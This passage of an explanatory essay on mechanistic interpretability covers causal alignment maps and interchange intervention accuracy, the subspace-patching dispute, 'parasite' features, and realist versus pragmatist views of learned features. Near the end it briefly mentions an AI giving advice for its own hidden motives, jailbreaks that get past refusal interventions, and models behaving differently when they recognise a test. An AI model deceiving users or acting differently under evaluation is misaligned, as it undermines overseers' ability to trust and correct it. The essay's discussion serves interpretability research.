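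A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces on its own. The reverse map can therefore send this combination to any unused activation, including one from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The map supplies the activation that makes the network match the algorithm, and the network only has to turn that activation into an output.

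Philosophers have raised this problem in debates about what it takes for a physical system to compute something. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if almost any mapping between a system's physical states and computational states is enough for the system to compute something, claims about computation become trivial.

### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can by training small reversible neural networks as alignment maps. On the equality task, these maps reached close to 100% IIA for the two equalities in all three layers, so the drop in the later layers disappeared. For the algorithm that stores the identity of w, IIA stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. On an equality network with random weights, the most complex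 map still scored over 80%.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The algorithm's variable was whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The randomly initialised models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The ability to pick the right name must therefore have come largely from the map.

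Simpler maps were enough later in training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and a linear map came close only for the fully trained model.

These maps also worked on test sentences they had not been trained on, which is puzzling. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, because it treats every input separately, and nothing in the theorem implies that a learned map would generalise. Sutter and colleagues leave the question open, but part of the answer may be that the test sentences used names seen in training. In their experiment with different names for training and testing, IIA on the test sentences was low. The map may have learned how to make the network produce each particular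 name, much as a probe on a control task learns a random label for each word and applies it in new sentences.

They call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, while a sufficiently flexible map can find variables that aren't there. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how flexible the map should be. They faced the same trade-off with probes, and the remedies proposed then, such as control tasks and description length, never settled it.

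### The dispute over subspace patching

A related dispute began with a much simpler kind of map. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping the value along a single direction can change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use. Their smallest example copies a number x to the output y through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

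y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the number. Patching along a direction v of length one, from an input with activation h′, gives

h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two neurons and leaves out the third. Patching along v from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gives the activation (3, 2, 1) and the output 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for x′, as if v carried the number. The patch works because the disconnected neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and patching along v transfers that difference to the dormant neuron.

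Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small by using DAS to find a direction for the position of the names in indirect object identification. They searched inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the full activation after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from the output, or from the attention heads that copy the name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's average score advantage over the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

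| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Full activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP did not have the intended effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction works through a dormant pathway and that the other direction is genuine.

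Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same removal test to the third neuron of the small network, which clearly carries the number. The neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

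The same calculation gives 2.6 for the suspicious direction, which is better than the genuine direction's score. Rescaling the remaining part to length one gives exactly 5 for both directions, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects it. Wu and colleagues incorrectly say that this rescaling would make the third neuron look even worse. The test fails to identify the suspicious direction with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange their roles. But they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components.

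Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 result. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a 50% reduction in the logit difference can mean very little, such as a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but the change in this case is much larger. GPT-2 normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the other name, and a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference would lower this to between 6 and 7 times. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a single one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

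Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may fit only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

A random baseline casts more doubt on the MLP direction than the removal test does. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction in it that affected the model's behaviour, and the effect was even stronger. A successful patch there is therefore poor evidence about what the MLP learned.

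### What a linear map buys

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the constructions the theorem relies on. A linear map can't encode a lookup from each activation to the input that produced it, and it can't multiply d by a to create a missing equality. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, so a high score was some evidence of what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

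Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks encode concepts linearly. If a linear map fails, the network may lack the variable or may encode it non-linearly. In the third layer of the equality network, rotations, which are linear, found neither equality relation, while non-linear maps found both. The scores alone don't show which result to believe. A linear search also tests a concept together with the way the analyst defines it. In Othello-GPT, "black" and "white" fail as linear variables while "mine" and "yours" succeed, although both pairs describe the same discs.

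The assumption is plausible but unproven for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. They do cite small recurrent networks that learn non-linear encodings when they learn to repeat sequences. Those networks store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length.

Even linear maps can produce variables the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior does not change. A researcher could then take a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls verb number, and replace the model's value along it with the value from a sentence with a feminine subject. This would change "is" to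 "are", and the model would appear to follow the absurd rule that women take plural verbs.

One theorem shows that an invertible linear map can always link a feature of the input to the model's output if one direction separates the inputs by that feature clearly enough and another direction controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear function of just two coordinates linked gender to verb number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

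The same kind of map gave a more believable result for Llama 3.1 8B. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark included the hypothesis that the model does too. Researchers could not find this variable with rotations, but they could with the slightly more flexible map, and changing it raised or lowered the sum by 10 as expected. However, removing the two coordinates the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model could have compensated for the loss, as networks sometimes do. More tellingly, the researchers could use the same information about carrying to change the sum by amounts other than 10. If the map can link that information to an arbitrary change in the answer, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries a one.

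### Limiting and checking the map

One proposal is to limit how much a map can amplify its input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. This could block some of the false links in *Parasite Features*, where the proof relies on stretching a small difference between inputs until it changes the output. Rotations would still be allowed because they preserve length, and they can also create false links.

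Researchers can also check how a variable behaves without intervention. Sutter, Yao and colleagues plotted the two coordinates of their maps and recorded the output at each point. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false links, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Makelov and colleagues traced their genuine direction to the attention heads that write the position signal. That direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one the name-copying heads are most sensitive to. This evidence is stronger than a high score alone, but researchers must already know the circuit to obtain it.

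Testing on new kinds of input is more widely applicable. Wu and colleagues insist on separate training and test examples, and the failure on new names shows that the test examples must differ from the training examples in the right way. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about implementation. A map that scores perfectly on names from its training examples but fails on new ones would do badly by that standard.

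None of these checks guarantees a unique answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between two models under every corresponding intervention may not show where the network represents each variable. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which quantity a study estimates, which interventions it allows, and which explanations those interventions cannot distinguish. Their example is a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some way. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method cannot recover either one separately, whatever names the researcher gives the results.

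## Are the features found the model's own?

Several descriptions of a network can pass the same causal tests, and researchers disagree about what follows from that. Some think one description is right and better methods will find it. Others doubt that networks use human concepts, or think a description only needs to be useful.

### The case for realism

Realists hold that a trained network computes with definite features, which exist whether or not anyone has found them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posit to explain what they observe. On their view, every network that generalises contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent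 that it predicts both the network's output and its activations at each layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They apply this reasoning first to networks, whose accurate predictions about unseen data would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, it would be a miracle for it to be badly wrong. They conclude that features are real and that each network has a single ideal explanation.

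Networks pick up some structure in their data, but that structure need not match a human concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

The argument about explanations depends on how many wrong ones would pass the same tests. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate explanations is right, that right ones always pass, and that 5% of wrong ones pass too. The chance that an explanation is right, given that it passes, is then

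0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a Bayesian version of Putnam's argument that accounts for such base rates, but nobody knows the rates for explanations of large networks. In XOR networks small enough for researchers to search exhaustively, thousands of explanations passed. The argument also gives no reason why only one explanation should succeed.

Steering provides more direct evidence. A researcher adds a direction to the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes as expected. In Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration from 2024, Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. Other researchers have found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, report a similar effect in AlphaZero, a program that learned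 chess by playing against itself. They mixed a concept's direction v into the activation z of a position:

z̃ = (1 − α) z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

α and β set the size of the change. After this change, AlphaZero found the right move more often on puzzles that called for the concept. The gain was largest for directions that had best separated new examples of the concept.

Joshi and colleagues reply that steering shows only that a direction can be used to control the model. The direction may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. To claim that the model represents the concept, a researcher should also show that the direction works on different kinds of text, leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and has effects that combine predictably with those of other interventions. They also cite a case where a probe decoded a concept accurately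 but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

Realists also point to similar features in different networks. The early layers of image classifiers, for instance, contain edge detectors much like those engineers used to design by hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and predict better. They suggest that the networks are converging on the true structure of whatever generated the data. Similarity across networks is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of one method on one network. But different models often share training data and architectures, and researchers usually compare them with the same tools, which could explain some of the similarity.

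### Features with no meaning outside the program

Much work on SAEs goes further than realism requires. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) describes the view that nearly every feature a network uses is a direction, and that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely, and someone could check its safety by going through the entries.

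Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that many features are directions but doubts the rest. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. The counter has a precise job, but it does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had such a counter, someone reading the passages on which it was most active would probably find no theme or a misleading one, because the counter makes sense only to someone who already understands the loop.

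This example is hypothetical, but Smith reports a milder case from a small Pythia model. Within a circuit for relative clauses, several latents seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural. But the passages that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested narrower meanings. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use can differ between contexts.

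A model may also have no feature for a rule it follows. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess program could look up a stored rule about how knights move. Another could have circuits that together follow the rule, although no part of the program stores it. A catalogue of the second program's features, however large, would miss the rule.

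The loop counter is compatible with realism, since it would be one of the network's own variables if the network has any. But it counts against the assumption that such variables match concepts people already use to describe text. Tacit knowledge is a bigger problem for realists, because a network with tacit knowledge of a concept would behave as if it had the concept without having any state that represents it.

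In a comment below the essay, Smith adds that if the strong view is right, a large, well-tuned SAE should converge on a set of true features, and says that researchers had found no sign of this even in toy models. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs has since recovered nearly all the features in an artificial dataset, but researchers can't run the same check on a language model because they don't know which features the SAE should find.

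### Removing the unit should remove the concept

Freiesleben thinks researchers are too quick to say that a network represents a human concept, and proposes a definition they can test. Part U of a model represents a concept C if it meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: U becomes active when the model receives instances of C.
- Functional role: removing or changing U also removes or changes the part that C plays in the model's predictions.

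U can be a single unit or a combination of parts. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it.

Freiesleben applies this test to network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. People had outlined concepts such as "airplane" in photographs. Bau and colleagues compared each outline with the region of the image where a unit was most active, using the score

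IoU = area of overlap / area covered by either region

and counted a unit as a detector for the concept if the score was above 0.04. If the two regions are the same size and share a fraction s of their area, the score is s / (2 − s), so a score of 0.04 corresponds to an overlap of only about 8%. Even the best published examples scored about 0.30, an overlap of 46%. The scores fell when Bau and colleagues rotated the activations, so the matches were not just chance. But coactivation was weak, and in one network as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

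In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested the functional role of units by removing them. This had little effect on overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference, and takes this as evidence that they do not represent the concept.

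This inference is weaker than the rest of the argument. When one airplane unit is removed, others could take over its role, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2, so a proper test would remove all 37 together. The conclusion also applies only to single units. Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn human concepts and spread them over many units, as most researchers who look for directions now assume.

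The definition has trouble with concepts that change together, such as the colour and the owner of a disc in Othello-GPT. Removing a part can also harm a prediction for reasons unrelated to the concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a condition from Harding (2023) that it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. If the airplane units represent airplanes, copying their activity into the activations for a photograph of a harbour should make the classifier more likely to report an airplane. This is a stricter test because the researcher has to predict a specific error, whereas removal can cause errors of any kind.

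### Alien concepts and new words

A network may also use concepts that people don't understand. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for those that matter to the network's computation but that nobody could translate into human terms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability can succeed only if alien concepts are rare or unimportant, a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism. The strong form holds that people could understand everything important about how a model behaves, given enough time and the right tools. The weak form holds that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true. Both also seem hard to refute, because when researchers fail to explain a feature, the concept may be alien or their methods may be poor.

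Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for unfamiliar concepts. They assume that even concepts people and machines seem to share differ on closer inspection, and they expect the gap to widen as machines outperform people at more tasks. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind readers that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

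One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language could express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this but reply that short words are easier to combine. Without the word "house", for instance, English could not have formed "houseboat" and "courthouse".

To test the idea, they added a new word w to the vocabulary of a Gemma model. They trained only the word's embedding E_w, the vector that represents it, and left the rest of the model fixed. Each training example consisted of a prompt x containing the word, a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training minimised

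E[L(x, y_c, y_r)] over E_w

where the loss L rewards the model for favouring y_c over y_r. When a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves exactly as before.

In the length experiment, they added to general instructions a request to ensure that the answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, replacing "ensure" with the new word. On the test instructions, ordinary Gemma never met either length requirement, but with the new word it met them much more often.

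In the diversity experiment, a stronger model wrote a series of answers to each instruction, each meant to differ from the ones before. The new word was trained to favour the latest answer over the one before it. Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within n attempts with probability

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

which is 69% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 40. Ordinary Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, and its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 attempts. This is close to the 2 in 9 expected from a model that gives only two answers. With the new word, its guesses were far more varied.

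Both experiments teach a human concept to a model, so they show that a new word can control a model but not that people can learn one of its concepts. A third experiment starts from the model's own concept of a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each instruction, and the new word was trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When the prompt asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When the prompt asked for one that was "extremely not" good, one response refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, and the average score was 3.2.

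The word evidently works in combinations it was not trained on, as an ordinary word would. But the researchers chose its subject, the quality of answers, in advance. People can also learn what the word means only by looking at the answers and describing what the answers have in common, which is how researchers label latents.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search that explores possible continuations of a game. They looked for directions that could explain why it preferred one continuation to another, using positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. For each candidate concept they found the sparsest vector v that satisfied

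v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t at every step t

where z⁺_t is an activation along the continuation AlphaZero chose and z⁻_t an activation along a worse one. (In some cases the inequality was reversed, because a plan can also work by preventing something.)

The researchers then filtered the candidates twice. First, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then chose the same moves as the final version in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty by keeping a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

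"Novel" has a narrow meaning here because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network. The filter therefore compares the positions that arise in two collections of games, rather than measuring what human players know.

Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table gives the results without names, as the study does.

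| Grandmaster | Puzzles per phase | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, these percentages amount to 13 of 52 correct answers before studying the concepts and 24 of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. On a concept that involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, one player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. On another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

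The design avoids the problem of naming concepts, because the players learned from examples. But Schut and colleagues compared the players' scores only with their own earlier scores. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have picked up AlphaZero's general preferences, such as valuing space over material, instead of the particular concepts. The researchers did run a check with the computer student, which improved much less when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A group of players who studied random positions would have provided the same check for people.

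The results suggest that humans can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned. They provide little evidence about how common alien concepts are, because the researchers had already discarded every candidate that the computer student could not learn.

### Features as tools

Pragmatists judge a set of features by what people can do with it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) accepts that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods for acting on known concepts, but argues that they are much more useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. For instance, a health researcher could use an SAE to find an unknown concept that predicts an outcome.

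This use avoids most of the dispute about realism. If the concept also predicts the outcome in new patients, it doesn't matter whether the language model had been using it. They also propose looking for unknown concepts that bias a model's outputs. Saying that a concept biases the outputs is a claim about the model, so a researcher would still need to change the concept in the input and check whether the output changes.

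Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose a more general pragmatism. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks that bring them closer to a practical goal, and judge their methods by the results. Realists can accept part of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on its purpose, because someone who wants a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants to roughly steer a model.

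Different purposes also require researchers to pin down different things. Suppose that one method describes an activation as h and another as h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix that mixes the features together. For any linear classifier with weights w,

w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·h′

so both descriptions work equally well for classification, even if the individual features in h′ make no sense. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering needs more than this, namely the right group of directions for a concept, though mixing within the group may do no harm. Editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual features. Success at classification is therefore weak evidence that a set of features will work for editing.

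### Whether there is a fact to find

Joshi and colleagues argue that what researchers can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. On this view, evidence leaves researchers with a set of explanations that they cannot tell apart using the available tests, and a new kind of test may narrow that set further.

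In the example, one filing was already magnetised before anyone tried the magnet, so there was a fact of the matter before there was a test for it. Some disputes about networks have been similar, such as the one over Othello-GPT, where the new test was a linear probe with different labels. Researchers are unusually well placed to find new tests because they can read and change any number in a network exactly.

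In other cases no test would help. Suppose an autoencoder encodes an activation x as r(x) and rebuilds it as q(r(x)). For any invertible function a, a second autoencoder could encode x as a⁻¹(r(x)) and apply a before q, which gives

q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

The two reconstruct every activation identically, but one might have separate latents for speech and music while the other mixes them. A sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, though not necessarily all.

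If two descriptions also agree about the result of every possible intervention, no experiment could show that only one of them is the network's own. The claims they share can still be true or false of the network, but their differences are a choice of description, like the choice between metres and feet. For example, the XOR neuron can be read as either NAND or NOR, and a realist can be confident about the three ranges of its activation without choosing a gate.

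In practice, the more common problem may be claims that go beyond their evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods had shown. For instance, a paper might refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour when patching had shown only that changing certain components was enough to change the output. The count depends on how one reads words like "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to the field's unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. Many of these claims could be tested further, so it would be premature to say that there is no fact about whether they are true.

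### Predicting a new situation

Usefulness is a less reliable guide to what a model will do in untested situations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine an AI that recommends a stock. Its past successes are a reason to trust it, but a poor one if it has its own motives for the advice, and an investor would want to know its reasons. Joshi and colleagues note that an intervention that makes a model refuse harmful requests in tests may not work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes on SAE latents that failed on new kinds of data.

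However, predicting a new case does not require a single true description, as long as every explanation that fits the evidence so far gives the same answer for that case. The NAND and NOR readings meet this condition. For the lie detector of von Klinski and colleagues, the choice of explanation matters, because "true" and "what the assistant would normally say" give different answers when the assistant has learned a falsehood.

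So a pragmatist needs to rule out the explanations that would predict something else, and success on the original task doesn't do that. Joshi and colleagues make the same objection to relying on measurable tasks alone. Nobody can list every explanation in E, but researchers can look for inputs on which the known explanations predict different behavior and test the model on those.

Sometimes those tests need no access to the network's internals. Interpretability tools did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of changing a prompt. A realist can reply that these tools do not yet recover the right features. Until they do, varied behavioural tests may better predict what a model will do in many new situations, though such tests are least reliable for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.
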